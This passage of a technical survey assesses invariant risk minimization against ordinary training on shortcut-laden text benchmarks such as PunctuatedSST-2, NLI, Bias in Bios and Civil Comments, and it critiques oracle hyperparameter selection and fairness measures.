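3. Train ERM on data of the same size in which the shortcut does not predict the label. If the worst group remains almost as bad, its low accuracy has another cause, such as difficult images or inconsistent labels. $K$ offers a cheaper version of this check when group labels are available, and a value near zero or below it should prompt a closer look.

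4. Make sure that the training environments do not already reveal the reversal. Salaudeen and Koyejo added an environment with a reversed colour correlation to the training data of Colored MNIST, and the large gap between the worst test environment and the others mostly disappeared. Such a benchmark may still be useful, but it no longer tests an unseen reversal.

5. Compare methods at more than one training set size. In one version of Colored MNIST in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, ERM was 13 points behind a network trained on grayscale images when both had 500 training examples, but only 3 points behind with 2,000. IRM's lead over ERM shrank from 3 points to 1.

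6. Plot in-distribution against out-of-distribution accuracy for many models. Include some that stopped early and some that fitted the training set completely, and compare models of similar quality where possible. A steeply rising line is a reason to doubt that the benchmark penalizes shortcuts. A falling line is a reason to check the labels before blaming one.

7. See whether the ranking of methods survives a change that should not matter. Citybirds is a good model for this, because it keeps the birds and group sizes of Waterbirds and replaces only the type of background. If a method wins on one and does badly on the other, its success probably depends on details of the images.

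8. If the benchmark consists of examples that someone selected because better models fail on them, test the selection on new images as well as new models. One way is to learn what distinguishes the selected images in one half of the test set, use that to select images from the other half, and check whether better models do worse on those too.

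## Testing invariant learning on shortcuts inserted into text

The Colored MNIST design needs only a cue that the designer can add to any input and correlate with the label to a chosen degree. In text, that cue can be a punctuation mark, an unrelated word or a name.

### Punctuation in place of colour

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, adapted SST-2, a standard set of short film-review excerpts labelled positive or negative. Their version, PunctuatedSST-2, takes three steps:

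1. Flip each label with probability 0.25.
2. Remove any punctuation mark from the end of the text.
3. Add a full stop if the label is positive and an exclamation mark if it is negative, but use the wrong mark with probability $p^e$.

As in Colored MNIST, $p^e$ is 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment. The table gives accuracy on new examples from each environment.

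| Method | Mark right 80% of the time | Mark right 90% | Mark right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.2 | 81.8 | 30.4 |
| IRM | 57.7 | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| ERM, trained without the shortcut | 58.7 | 65.8 | 61.5 |

IRM matched the network that never saw the shortcut. The scores are low because the model averages word vectors and so ignores word order. Such models reach about 80% on SST-2 with clean labels, so the label noise limits accuracy to about $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 65\%$.

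The result is weak evidence of what a practitioner could have achieved. Choe and colleagues tried 50 hyperparameter settings and kept the one with the highest minimum accuracy over the three test sets, including the reversed one. This is oracle selection, done on the same examples used for the reported scores. Each test set also has only about 291 examples, so one run's accuracy has a standard error of nearly 3 points.

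Label noise matters as much for text as it does for images. When Choe and colleagues removed it from Colored MNIST, ERM scored 92.7% at test and IRM 91.0%, while a network trained on grayscale digits reached 97.9%. The shortcut still lowered ERM's accuracy somewhat, and IRM did not recover the loss. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) found a similar limit on PunctuatedSST-2. IRMv1 came close to the optimum with 25% label noise, but without noise it did much worse than the paper's own variant of IRM.

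Choe and colleagues ran another image experiment that is relevant to text, where the link between words and labels is rarely identical in two sources. They kept the usual 10-point difference in colour's reliability between the training environments and made the label noise differ too. IRM still reached 70.4% when the noise rates differed by 5 points. At 10 points, when shape and colour varied equally, it fell to about 50%, and with larger differences it approached ERM's score. IRM relies on whichever cue varies less, so if one review site had much less consistent ratings than another, it could use the punctuation instead of the words.

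### Natural language inference

PunctuatedSST-2 combines a simple model with an artificial shortcut. In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) made both the model and the shortcut more realistic in stages. Their task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis).

The first stage used toy sentences of one or two letters, with 25% label noise and an added letter as the shortcut. In training, that letter matched the label 80% or 90% of the time. When the test data reversed the shortcut and had no label noise, ERM scored 0% and IRM scored 100%.

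In the second stage, Dranker and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on SNLI, a large set of real sentence pairs with three labels. They put one of three artificial tokens in front of each hypothesis. The token matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, and they added no label noise.

| Method | Token right 80% of the time | Token right 33% | Token never right |
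|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.5 | 85.2 | 79.2 |
| IRM | 92.3 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| ERM, trained without tokens | 90.0 | 89.3 | 88.9 |

When the token was always wrong, ERM scored 9.8 points lower than the network trained without tokens, and IRM recovered 4.3 of those points. The token was less useful to both methods than in the toy version, because BERT was about 90% accurate from the sentences alone and the token was right only 80% of the time.

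The last stage used shortcuts that SNLI and MultiNLI already contain. Some hypotheses give away their label without the premise, for example through a negation word, and a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words is more likely to be entailed. Nobody can set the strength of such a shortcut directly, so Dranker and colleagues built their environments by sampling:

1. Train a model that sees only the shortcut, such as one that reads the hypothesis but not the premise.
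2. Call an example unbiased if this model's output is close to a uniform guess.
3. Call the other examples aligned if the model predicts the right label and misaligned if it does not, and drop those where its top two labels are nearly tied.
4. Sample $m$ aligned, $n$ misaligned and $k$ unbiased examples, so that the bias has strength $m/(m+n)$ and prevalence $(m+n)/(m+n+k)$.

For instance, 700 aligned, 300 misaligned and 220 unbiased examples give a strength of 0.7 and a prevalence of 0.82. The training environments had strengths of 0.7 and 0.9.

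IRM's advantage was now small. On misaligned SNLI examples it scored 65.1%, compared with 62.6% for ERM, but on unbiased examples it scored 1.8 points lower than ERM. For word overlap in MultiNLI, its F1 score (an accuracy measure suited to classes of unequal size) on misaligned examples was 64.1, compared with 62.7 for ERM. With five runs per method, the standard errors of these two leads are about 1.2 and 1.9 points, so the second could easily be due to chance. The misaligned SNLI examples may also be hard regardless of the bias, since human annotators disagreed about them more often. On two outside test sets with somewhat different biases, IRM did no better than ERM.

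These results at least don't rely on oracle selection, because Dranker and colleagues used validation data built like the training environments to decide when to stop training. That may explain part of the contrast with Choe and colleagues' results.

### Prevalence, strength and data size

Dranker and colleagues then varied one property of the training data at a time:

- **Prevalence.** IRM's accuracy on misaligned examples rose with the share of examples that carried the shortcut. With inserted tokens, it overtook ERM only at high prevalence.
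- **Strength.** As the correlation grew stronger, ERM got worse. IRM roughly held its accuracy with inserted tokens and declined more slowly than ERM with natural shortcuts.
- **Data size.** With natural shortcuts, ERM did better on small training sets. For word overlap, IRM was ahead only at the largest size.

The IRMv1 penalty is a squared gradient, which may explain why prevalence matters. If a predictor uses the shortcut only where it appears, halving the prevalence halves the average gradient and so divides the penalty by four, but it only halves the shortcut's benefit to the training loss. IRM therefore needs a larger penalty weight to discourage a rare shortcut, and inserting a token into every example gives it the easiest case.

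Some IRM runs on the smaller natural datasets collapsed to near-chance accuracy. A practitioner could detect this on the training data and retrain, but Dranker and colleagues kept those runs in their results.

The study's environments all differ in the strength of a chosen bias, though later work has misdescribed them as MultiNLI's genres, such as fiction or telephone speech. The study is therefore evidence that IRM helps only modestly under favourable conditions, but it did not test IRM on environments that come with the data.

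### Three ways for a shortcut to arise

In all of these inserted-token tests, the designer set the shortcut according to the label. Real correlations have other origins too. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) asked whether the origin affects IRM. They compared three causal structures, where $Y$ is the label and $Z$ is a hidden variable that determines the spurious feature of the text.

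| Mechanism | Causal graph | Parameter | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | $Y \to Z \to$ feature | Probability that $Z$ matches $Y$ | 0.70 and 0.90 | 0 |
| Confounding | $Y \leftarrow U \to Z \to$ feature | Probability that $Z$ differs from $U$ | 0.01 and 0.10 | 1 |
| Selection bias | $Y \to S \leftarrow Z \to$ feature | Share of examples where $Z$ matches $Y$ | 0.70 and 0.90 | 0 |

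In the label-generated case, the label produces the feature, as in Colored MNIST. Grunenwald and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels and then inserted a class-specific word, such as "moon" or "sun", before every common function word.

Under confounding, a hidden cause $U$ influences both the label and the inserted word. The effect of $U$ on the label stays fixed, and only the word's reliability as a sign of $U$ changes. If the effect of $U$ on the label also changed, IRM would have no stable relationship to find.

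Selection bias can create a spurious correlation without any words being inserted into the text. The variable $S$ records whether an example enters the dataset. Because $S$ depends on both $Y$ and $Z$, selection makes $Y$ and $Z$ correlated among the examples that remain. Grunenwald and colleagues imitated this by keeping more of the examples in which an existing property of the text matched the label.

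The three tasks were to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, which of four topics an AG News article covers, and whether an IMDB plot description belongs to a thriller or a romance. The properties selected as shortcuts were the star rating for Amazon and text length for the other two. For example, most romances in the training set had long descriptions and most thrillers had short ones, but in the test set every romance had a short description and every thriller a long one.

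The IMDB task also tests a different causal direction, because the genre shapes the description. In this direction, the mix of classes must stay constant across environments. Suppose a description is three times as likely for a romance as for a thriller. The film has a 75% chance of being a romance if the genres are equally common, but only 50% if a quarter of the films are romances. If the mix varied, the best prediction from the same words would change between environments, and an invariance penalty could do harm. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this by balancing the classes in every environment.

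### Nine comparisons

In every model, a frozen DistilBERT (a small pretrained language model) turned each text into 768 numbers, and only the linear classifier on top of it was trained. ERM and IRM therefore differed only in their objective. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Mechanism and dataset | ERM, in-distribution | IRM, in-distribution | ERM, OOD | IRM, OOD | OOD gain |
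|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated, Amazon | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 | 55.5 |
| Label-generated, AG News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 | 38.1 |
| Label-generated, IMDB | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 | 58.1 |
| Confounding, Amazon | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 | 13.7 |
| Confounding, AG News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 | 45.5 |
| Confounding, IMDB | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 | 6.9 |
| Selection bias, Amazon | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 | 17.7 |
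| Selection bias, AG News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 | 8.0 |
| Selection bias, IMDB | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 | 49.2 |

IRM scored higher than ERM in all nine OOD comparisons, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but 2.2 to 11.7 points lower in distribution. The size of the OOD gain depended mostly on how poorly ERM did, since ERM's OOD scores ranged from 11.7% to 75.6% while IRM's ranged from 63.8% to 83.6%.

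The gains under selection bias are compatible with the theory of Ahuja and colleagues, in which ERM and IRM both reach the right predictor under one form of this bias. In that form, the core feature alone determines the label, so the shortcut adds no information. A review's text does not fully determine whether readers will vote it helpful, so the star rating adds information even for a classifier that uses the text.

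IRM probably did not completely remove the classifier's reliance on the shortcuts. On Amazon with label-generated words, it scored 75.8% in distribution and 67.2% at test, although a classifier that ignored the inserted words should do about as well on both. The table also lacks a model trained without the shortcut, which Choe and colleagues and Dranker and colleagues both included, so it cannot show how much of the possible improvement IRM achieved.

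### The gap between environments

Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the gap between the two training environments while keeping the shortcut's average strength the same. With no gap, IRM did no better than ERM. A small gap was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened. Choe and colleagues had found the same pattern in Colored MNIST, where IRM did better than chance once the gap reached 5 points.

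The two-bit model of Colored MNIST gives a rough estimate of how small the gap between environments can be. At a penalty weight of 100, which Grunenwald and colleagues used in the nine comparisons, the shape-only predictor has a lower objective than the colour-only one once the gap exceeds about 4 points. Researchers whose environments are very similar can compensate by raising the weight, but only if they have some way to tell how much to raise it.

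### How the penalty weight was chosen

According to the appendix, Grunenwald and colleagues compared OOD accuracy at weights of 50, 75, 100 and 125, and chose 100 because it was best or nearly best in 31 of 48 cases. The nine gains are therefore oracle results, like IRM's 65.2% on Colored MNIST in DomainBed.

They describe IRM as robust to the exact weight, but some of their search results are exceptions. With selection bias on AG News and 20% label noise, accuracy was 79.7% at a weight of 100 and 61.2% at 125. With label-generated words on AG News and no label noise, IRM with a weight of 100 reached 73.3%, below ERM's 80.7%. At 25% noise, IRM reached 80.5% and ERM 30.9%.

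Label noise may also explain some of the differences between datasets. Under selection bias, the main scores for Amazon and AG News resemble the noise-free runs in the search, while those for IMDB resemble the runs with 20% noise. If the main experiments used different noise levels, IMDB's gain of 49.2 points is not comparable with the gains on the other two datasets. In the noise-free search runs, IMDB's gain was 16.5 points.

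The evidence that IRM can handle a textual shortcut is weaker for confounding than for label-generated features and selection bias, at least until someone reruns the confounding experiments. In the search, ERM beat IRM under confounding on all three datasets at every noise level and weight, although the paper's text says that IRM always won. For AG News, ERM scored between 78.4% and 87.5% in the search but 24.4% in the main comparison. The two experiments must have used quite different settings, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Confounding may also have played no part in the choice of weight, because the count of 48 cases fits two mechanisms, while three would give 72.

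### Names that already mean something

"Moon" has no obvious connection with a helpful review, but many real shortcuts are related in meaning to the label. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, give the example of "Spielberg", which predicts a positive film review because many of the director's films are well liked. A pretrained model may have learned such associations before it is trained on the task.

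Grunenwald and colleagues tested this with ActorCorr, a set of film reviews. In 5% of the training reviews, they replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman or Adam Sandler. Freeman's name went into positive reviews and Sandler's into negative ones, always in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. They then scored three versions of each test review: the original, one with the name that matched its sentiment, and one with the name that contradicted it.

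| Test reviews | ERM | IRM, penalty weight 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Matching name | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Contradicting name | 57.4 | 67.1 |
| All three versions pooled | 73.9 | 70.4 |

IRM with a weight of 10 had the highest pooled accuracy, which the paper calls OOD accuracy, at 74.5%, but its lead of 0.6 points over ERM is about the size of the uncertainty. A weight of 100 looks worse than ERM only because a third of the test reviews contain a helpful name. On the original and contradicting versions alone, it averages 69.4%, compared with 66.7% for ERM. Whether IRM is worth using here depends on how often the names mislead in practice.

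The other measure is the drop in accuracy from the original reviews to those with the contradicting name, averaged over positive and negative reviews. It fell from 18.6 points with ERM to 14.6 with IRM at a penalty weight of 10 and 4.9 at a weight of 100. The 4.9 understates the names' remaining influence because it averages a 14.8-point drop on negative reviews with a 5.1-point rise on positive ones. The average size of the change is about 10 points, so IRM at this weight roughly halved the names' influence. A weight of 75 did better, with a 12.4-point drop on negative reviews and almost no change on positive ones. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the two names have unequal associations in DistilBERT, which a single penalty weight cannot correct equally.

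The best weight also depended on how common the names were. When names appeared in 25% of the training reviews, a weight of 50 gave higher pooled accuracy than ERM (72.8% versus 71.7%) and cut the average drop from 29.1 points to 11.5. When they appeared in 5%, the same weight lowered pooled accuracy by 0.7 points.

### From inserted tokens to real shortcuts

In Dranker and colleagues' main experiments, the largest gain on real sentences was 4.3 points, while Grunenwald and colleagues report gains of more than 50 points. The two sets of experiments differ in the model, the label noise, the number of inserted words and the rule for choosing the penalty weight, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

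The frozen encoder probably contributes. Unlike a fully fine-tuned language model, a linear classifier with 768 inputs cannot memorize thousands of flipped labels. Once a model fits every training example with high confidence, the gradient in the IRMv1 penalty is close to zero in all environments, so the penalty no longer distinguishes a shortcut from a core feature. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to fine-tuned models. The results are more directly relevant to someone who trains only a small classifier on stored text embeddings.

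Inserted words are also unusually conspicuous, because a word that appears before every "the" and "of" shifts the average of the token vectors much more than a single phrase that hints at the label would. Outside the selection-bias experiments, the strongest results therefore concern shortcuts that a designer could have deleted with search-and-replace.

Researchers can make such tests more realistic by starting from words that models already misuse. Wang and Culotta match sentences that are similar apart from one word and check whether the label changes when that word does. They train a classifier to recognize spurious words, using features of these matches and 200 to 300 hand-labelled words. They then measure accuracy on sentences where a spurious word should mislead a model, such as negative sentences that mention Spielberg.

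*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that needs fewer human labels. It finds words that are important to a model's predictions on one dataset but not on another for the same task, then replaces each with a synonym. In one kitchen-product review, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned a negative prediction positive. The method needs several datasets for the same task and would miss a shortcut that they all share.

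Both approaches assume that the shortcut is a word. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020), which applies IRM to toxic comments, points out that a model can read punctuation directly from its input, while the demographic identity in a comment is harder to infer. Deleting or swapping one token would not remove a cue like demographic identity.

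## When a sensitive attribute must be inferred from text

A *sensitive attribute* is a personal characteristic, such as race or gender, on which a prediction should not depend. Texts often contain *proxies* that indicate such an attribute without stating it. For example, a biography may mention a women's college, or a tweet may follow the grammar of a particular dialect. A classifier can use a proxy without first inferring the attribute. If most nurses in the training data are women, words that are more common in women's biographies will tend to predict "nurse", and ordinary training will give those words weight.

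Weak proxies can also predict gender well in combination, even when none of them looks suspicious alone. Suppose that five words each indicate the right gender 60% of the time, independently of one another. A majority vote among them is right 68.3% of the time, and deleting one word lowers this only to 64.8%. With 25 such words, the vote would be right 84.6% of the time.

### Occupations without names or pronouns

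In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) measured how much information about gender remains after the obvious markers are removed. They collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations. The first sentence of each gave the occupation ("is a registered nurse"), and a classifier had to predict it from the rest. The researchers inferred a binary gender label from pronouns and acknowledge that it leaves out people who do not fit it.

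They trained three types of classifier: logistic regression on the words present (a bag of words), logistic regression on averaged word vectors, and a recurrent neural network. Each had a second version, for which they deleted the person's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mrs". For each occupation $y$, they compared the true positive rates of women and men:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_y = P(\hat Y = y \mid \text{woman}, Y = y) - P(\hat Y = y \mid \text{man}, Y = y).$$

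With names and pronouns included, the bag-of-words classifier correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but 11.6% of those it correctly identified. If each list of correctly identified surgeons became the next pool of candidates, and the two rates stayed the same, women's share would fall to 4.4% after five rounds. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran similar simulations in which the gap between the two rates changed with women's share, and the imbalance also grew.

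Deleting the markers reduced the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but large gaps remained in some occupations. The gaps also still correlated with each occupation's share of women. For the bag-of-words classifier, this correlation fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

The researchers tested directly whether the edited biographies still contained information about gender by training classifiers to predict it. They used equal numbers of men and women from each occupation so that the classifiers could not rely on occupational words like "surgery". Accuracy was 65.5% with a bag of words and 68.2% with the neural network.

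A remaining gap does not prove that the occupation classifier uses gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that men and women may specialize differently within an occupation. If female surgeons more often worked in fields whose vocabulary resembles that of physicians, a classifier could miss them for that reason alone. Determining whether the classifier uses gender therefore requires looking at the words themselves.

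### Finding the proxy words

The neural network has an attention mechanism, which gives every word in a biography a weight. The weights add up to 1, and words with larger weights have more influence on the prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues used them to search for proxies:

1. Train a network to predict gender from the edited biographies.
2. Add up the attention weights of each word across the test biographies, and take the words with the highest totals as candidates.
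3. Train one occupation classifier with the explicit markers and one without.
4. Compare the attention that the two classifiers give to each candidate. A clear rise when the markers are gone suggests a proxy.

The candidates that appeared consistently were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". Without names and pronouns, the occupation classifier gave more attention to "women" in every occupation. Attention to "husband" and "wife" rose less.

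Part of any such rise is automatic, because deleting words that had 10% of the attention would raise the attention on the remaining words by about 11% on average, even if the network used them exactly as before. Comparing the candidates with neutral words would correct for this. Attention totals also favour common words, so a rare but revealing word, such as the name of a women's college, would rank low. Attention alone does not establish harm, since the classifier also attended to "women" in occupations with no gender gap. A more direct test is to replace a candidate word and check whether the prediction changes.

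De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted each word's correlation with gender and concluded that removing all the correlated words would not be feasible. They also found that a network trained without pronouns gave more attention to "she" at test time than a network trained with pronouns did. They attribute this to the pretrained word vectors, which place "she" near related words that the network did see in training. Anyone who removes pronouns from the training data therefore has to remove them from new texts as well.

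Pretrained word vectors can also help find proxies for attributes that nobody thought to check. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) clustered the vectors of first names into groups that differed in race, age and gender, including a cluster of Israeli names that they had not specified. They then searched for ordinary words that lay in the same direction as each group of names. These words are candidate proxies, and each still needs to be tested in the classifier that might use it.

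Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, replace attention with gradients. If $f_k(x)$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $x_i$ is one of the numbers that represent the text, their measure is

$$P = \sum_{k,i} w_k \left|\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\right| v_i.$$

The weights $w_k$ treat all classes equally, and $v_i$ is larger for inputs that carry more information about gender. To set $v_i$, the researchers train a second classifier to predict gender and measure how sensitive it is to each input. A word such as "volleyball" can then count as gendered if the dataset associates it with women.

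As a simplified example, suppose that "volleyball" has a gender weight of 0.8 and "hospital" has a gender weight of 0.2. If the occupation classifier's sensitivity is 0.05 to "volleyball" and 0.30 to "hospital", then $P$ is 0.10. If the sensitivities are swapped, $P$ is 0.25.

The second classifier was 98.8% accurate on Bias in Bios, compared with 68.2% for the best one that De-Arteaga and colleagues trained on edited text. It therefore probably relied mostly on names and pronouns, and little on indirect proxies such as the word "volleyball". Training it on edited biographies would make it rely more on those proxies.

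### Equal rates between groups can hide a proxy

Cheng, Mackey and colleagues (2021) used the same biographies in *Social Norm Bias* to show that closing the gap between men and women does not stop a classifier from using proxies for gender. They removed explicit gender markers from the biographies, trained a model to predict whether each had used "she" or "he", and used its output as a score for how feminine the writing was. Among women in the same occupation, they then measured the correlation between this score and the occupation classifier's predicted probability of the correct occupation.

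In occupations with few women, the classifiers tended to favour women whose biographies read as more masculine, while in occupations with many women they tended to favour those whose biographies read as more feminine. With averaged word vectors, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and the strength of the preference for more feminine biographies was 0.85.

One common correction sets a different decision threshold for each gender to equalize the true positive rates. This reduced the gender gap to zero but left the 0.85 figure unchanged, because a new threshold does not alter the ranking among women. A female surgeon with a masculine-sounding biography would still rank above an equally qualified woman without one. Adversarial training, which penalizes predictions that reveal gender, lowered the figure to 0.55 but had the largest gender gap of any method tried with word vectors.

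Some of these associations come from words relevant to the job, such as "computer" for a software engineer. When Cheng and colleagues excluded such words from the femininity score, the correlation after threshold adjustment fell to 0.60 for word vectors and to about zero for BERT. The evidence for this bias is therefore much weaker for BERT than for the simpler models.

### Dialect and biased labels

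In toxicity detection, labels can depend on dialect, a proxy for race. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. It also found that models trained on these data reproduced the pattern and were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in this dialect or by self-identified African Americans. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on five sets of Twitter data, by comparing their predictions for tweets in African American and Standard American English.

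Biased labels are harder to fix than a skewed sample. Suppose that 20% of tweets in each of two dialects are truly offensive. Annotators label all of these as offensive, but they also mislabel 5% of the inoffensive tweets in one dialect and 25% in the other. As a result, 24% of tweets in the first dialect and 40% in the second are labeled offensive, so a classifier that uses dialect will agree better with the labels, including those in a held-out test set.

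If annotators made the same mistakes in every environment, dialect would have a stable relationship to the recorded label. An invariance penalty would not help then, and the labels themselves would have to change. In an experiment by Sap and colleagues, annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told it was in African American English. This suggests telling annotators the dialect of each tweet and having them relabel at least a benchmark's test set before comparing training methods.

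### Two measures of fairness

*Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* uses two common measures in its experiments on toxic comments. Let $A$ be 1 if a comment is about a certain demographic group and 0 otherwise, $Y$ be 1 if the comment is toxic, and $\hat Y$ be the prediction.

*Demographic parity* requires a classifier to flag the same share of comments in both groups. The distance from it is

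$$\Delta_{DP} = \left|P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0) - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1)\right|.$$

*Equalized odds* requires equal error rates. Its distance is the average of two gaps, one among non-toxic comments and one among toxic ones:

$$\Delta_{EO} = \tfrac12 \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \left|P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y) - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y)\right|.$$

Both distances range from 0 to 1, often written as percentages, and 0 is the fairest value. But a classifier that guesses at random also scores 0 on both, so both should be read alongside accuracy. Equalized odds also assumes that the recorded labels are correct. In the dialect example, a classifier that reproduced those labels exactly would have an equalized odds distance of 0 while wrongly flagging 25% of inoffensive tweets in one dialect and 5% in the other.

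### Toxic comments with a reversed correlation

The data come from Civil Comments, in which about 450,000 comments are also annotated for the demographic groups they discuss. The attribute is the group a comment discusses, not the identity of its writer. About 28% of the comments about Black people are labelled toxic, compared with 11% overall.

The researchers built three environments of equal size. Half the comments in each were toxic, and half were about the chosen group. The identity and toxicity labels differed with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment, the same probabilities used for colour and label in Colored MNIST. The researchers added no label noise, since toxicity labels are already noisy. They converted each comment into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a pretrained model, then trained one logistic regression on these vectors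 with ERM and another with IRM. The results are percentages averaged over ten runs.

| Comments about | ERM, in-distribution | IRM, in-distribution | ERM, OOD | IRM, OOD | ERM, $\Delta_{EO}$ | IRM, $\Delta_{EO}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 85.3 | 80.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 | 49.6 | 29.8 |
| Muslims | 84.7 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| LGBTQ people | 84.4 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 60.5 | 38.2 | 23.6 |
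| Neurodiverse people | 83.0 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 62.5 | 26.9 | 25.0 |

IRM did better on the reversed test for three of the four groups, and its error rates were more equal for all four. These are oracle results because the researchers used test data to choose the hyperparameters. They tried 50 settings per method, discarded those that overfitted, and chose the one with the highest combined accuracy on the in-distribution and test data.

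It is possible to separate the use of identity from the ability to recognize toxicity. Let $s$ be the extra rate at which a classifier flags comments about the group, compared with other comments that have the same toxicity label. Let $t$ be the extra rate at which it flags toxic comments, compared with non-toxic ones in the same group. Both are averages over the two cases. If identity and toxicity disagree with probability $p$, the balanced design gives

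$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left[t + (1-2p)\,s\right].$$

Here $s$ equals $\Delta_{EO}$ as long as mentioning the group raises the flagging rate for both toxic and non-toxic comments. For comments about Black people, the test results then imply that $t$ is 0.361 for ERM and 0.400 for IRM. Putting these values into the formula with the training average of $p = 0.15$ gives in-distribution accuracies of 85.4% and 80.4%, very close to the reported figures.

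If identity were unrelated to toxicity ($p = 0.5$), the estimated accuracies would be 68.0% for ERM and 70.0% for IRM. Averaged over all four groups, they would be 70.2% and 70.6%. IRM therefore used identity less but was barely better at recognizing toxic comments. Its accuracy advantage depends on the correlation weakening or reversing, although its more equal error rates would be valuable in any case.

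IRM's accuracy was also far below the researchers' rough ceiling of 80.3%, which a logistic regression reached when trained and tested on comments that mention no demographic group. For comments about Black people, removing the remaining dependence on identity would raise IRM's test accuracy from 58.1% to about 70%. Closing the remaining gap of about 10 points would require recognizing toxicity better, unless comments about demographic groups are harder to judge.

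Demographic parity is a poor measure of fairness in this test. Only 10% of the test comments about the group are toxic, compared with 90% of the others, so a perfect classifier would have a demographic parity distance of 80%. The published distances for comments about Black people are 10.3% for ERM and 2.4% for IRM. ERM's distance is small only because its bias against the group partly cancels the real difference in toxicity.

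The published distances also seem too small. With the rates above, the definition gives 20.7% for ERM instead of the published 10.3%, and ERM's published values for the other three groups are also about half of what the definition implies. This may be because the calculation divided by the number of all comments instead of the number in each group.

### What IRM used instead of identity

In the first of two diagnostic experiments, the researchers added the sensitive attribute to each comment's vector as an explicit 0 or 1. This makes the misleading cue easier to use, so a classifier that relies on identity should do worse on the reversed test. ERM's accuracy fell by an average of 12 points across the four groups, and IRM's by 3. For comments about Black people, ERM's accuracy fell from 48.2% to 38.8% and IRM's from 58.1% to 56.0%.

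This is good evidence that IRM discourages a model from using a clearly marked attribute, but weaker evidence that it discourages the use of proxies. A penalty may suppress one clean input while the model still relies on many small cues in the text. IRM's equalized odds distance of 29.8% in the main experiment suggests that the model still used some of these cues.

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to find out what IRM had learned. They represented each comment by either the sum or the mean of its word vectors, again with the explicit attribute added. The sum and the mean point in the same direction, but the sum usually has a larger magnitude for longer comments. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups.

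| Representation | ERM, in-distribution | IRM, in-distribution | ERM, OOD | IRM, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 84.5 | 80.0 | 56.5 | 62.3 |
| Mean of word vectors | 85.1 | 50.0 | 12.0 | 50.0 |

The researchers conclude that comment length was probably the invariant feature behind IRM's results. But with averaged word vectors, IRM scored no better than chance even in distribution, which could also mean that training failed. The average still contains information about vocabulary, which should help to identify toxic comments. De-Arteaga and colleagues, for example, classified occupations successfully from averaged word vectors.

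A difference in scale could explain the failure. For a comment of 50 words, the mean vector is 1/50 as long as the sum. A logistic regression needs weights 50 times as large to make the same predictions from the mean, and the penalty on squared weights, which these models included, becomes 2,500 times as large. The explicit attribute stays at 0 or 1, so the model can use it with a much smaller penalty than the text. ERM's scores of 85.1% and 12.0% are almost exactly what the attribute alone would give.

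The selection rule could then have favoured an IRM model that was no better than guessing. Guessing scores 50% both in distribution and at test, for a total of 100, while a classifier that uses only identity scores about 85% in distribution and 10% at test, for a total of about 95. IRM's score of 50% therefore shows only that none of the settings tried did better than guessing by this rule.

The main experiment gives another reason for doubt. Its version of Sentence-BERT also averages over the words of a comment, so its vectors do not grow with length as the sum does, though they may still encode length in other ways.

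Two more runs could settle the question. One would multiply all the mean vectors by the same constant, which restores their scale without adding information about length. The other would leave the vectors unchanged and add the word count as a separate input. If only the second run made IRM work again, length would be the likely explanation. Either way, as the researchers warn, a feature such as length can be stable across two environments built from one website and fail on another site, such as Twitter, where posts have a length limit.

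### Gender in ten pairs of professions

Grunenwald and colleagues obtained much larger gains on Bias in Bios in 2026. They trained classifiers to distinguish a profession in which most biographies are of men from one in which most are of women. The person's gender was typical of the profession in 99% of biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test set. For physicians and nurses, this meant that every physician in the test set was a woman and every nurse was a man.

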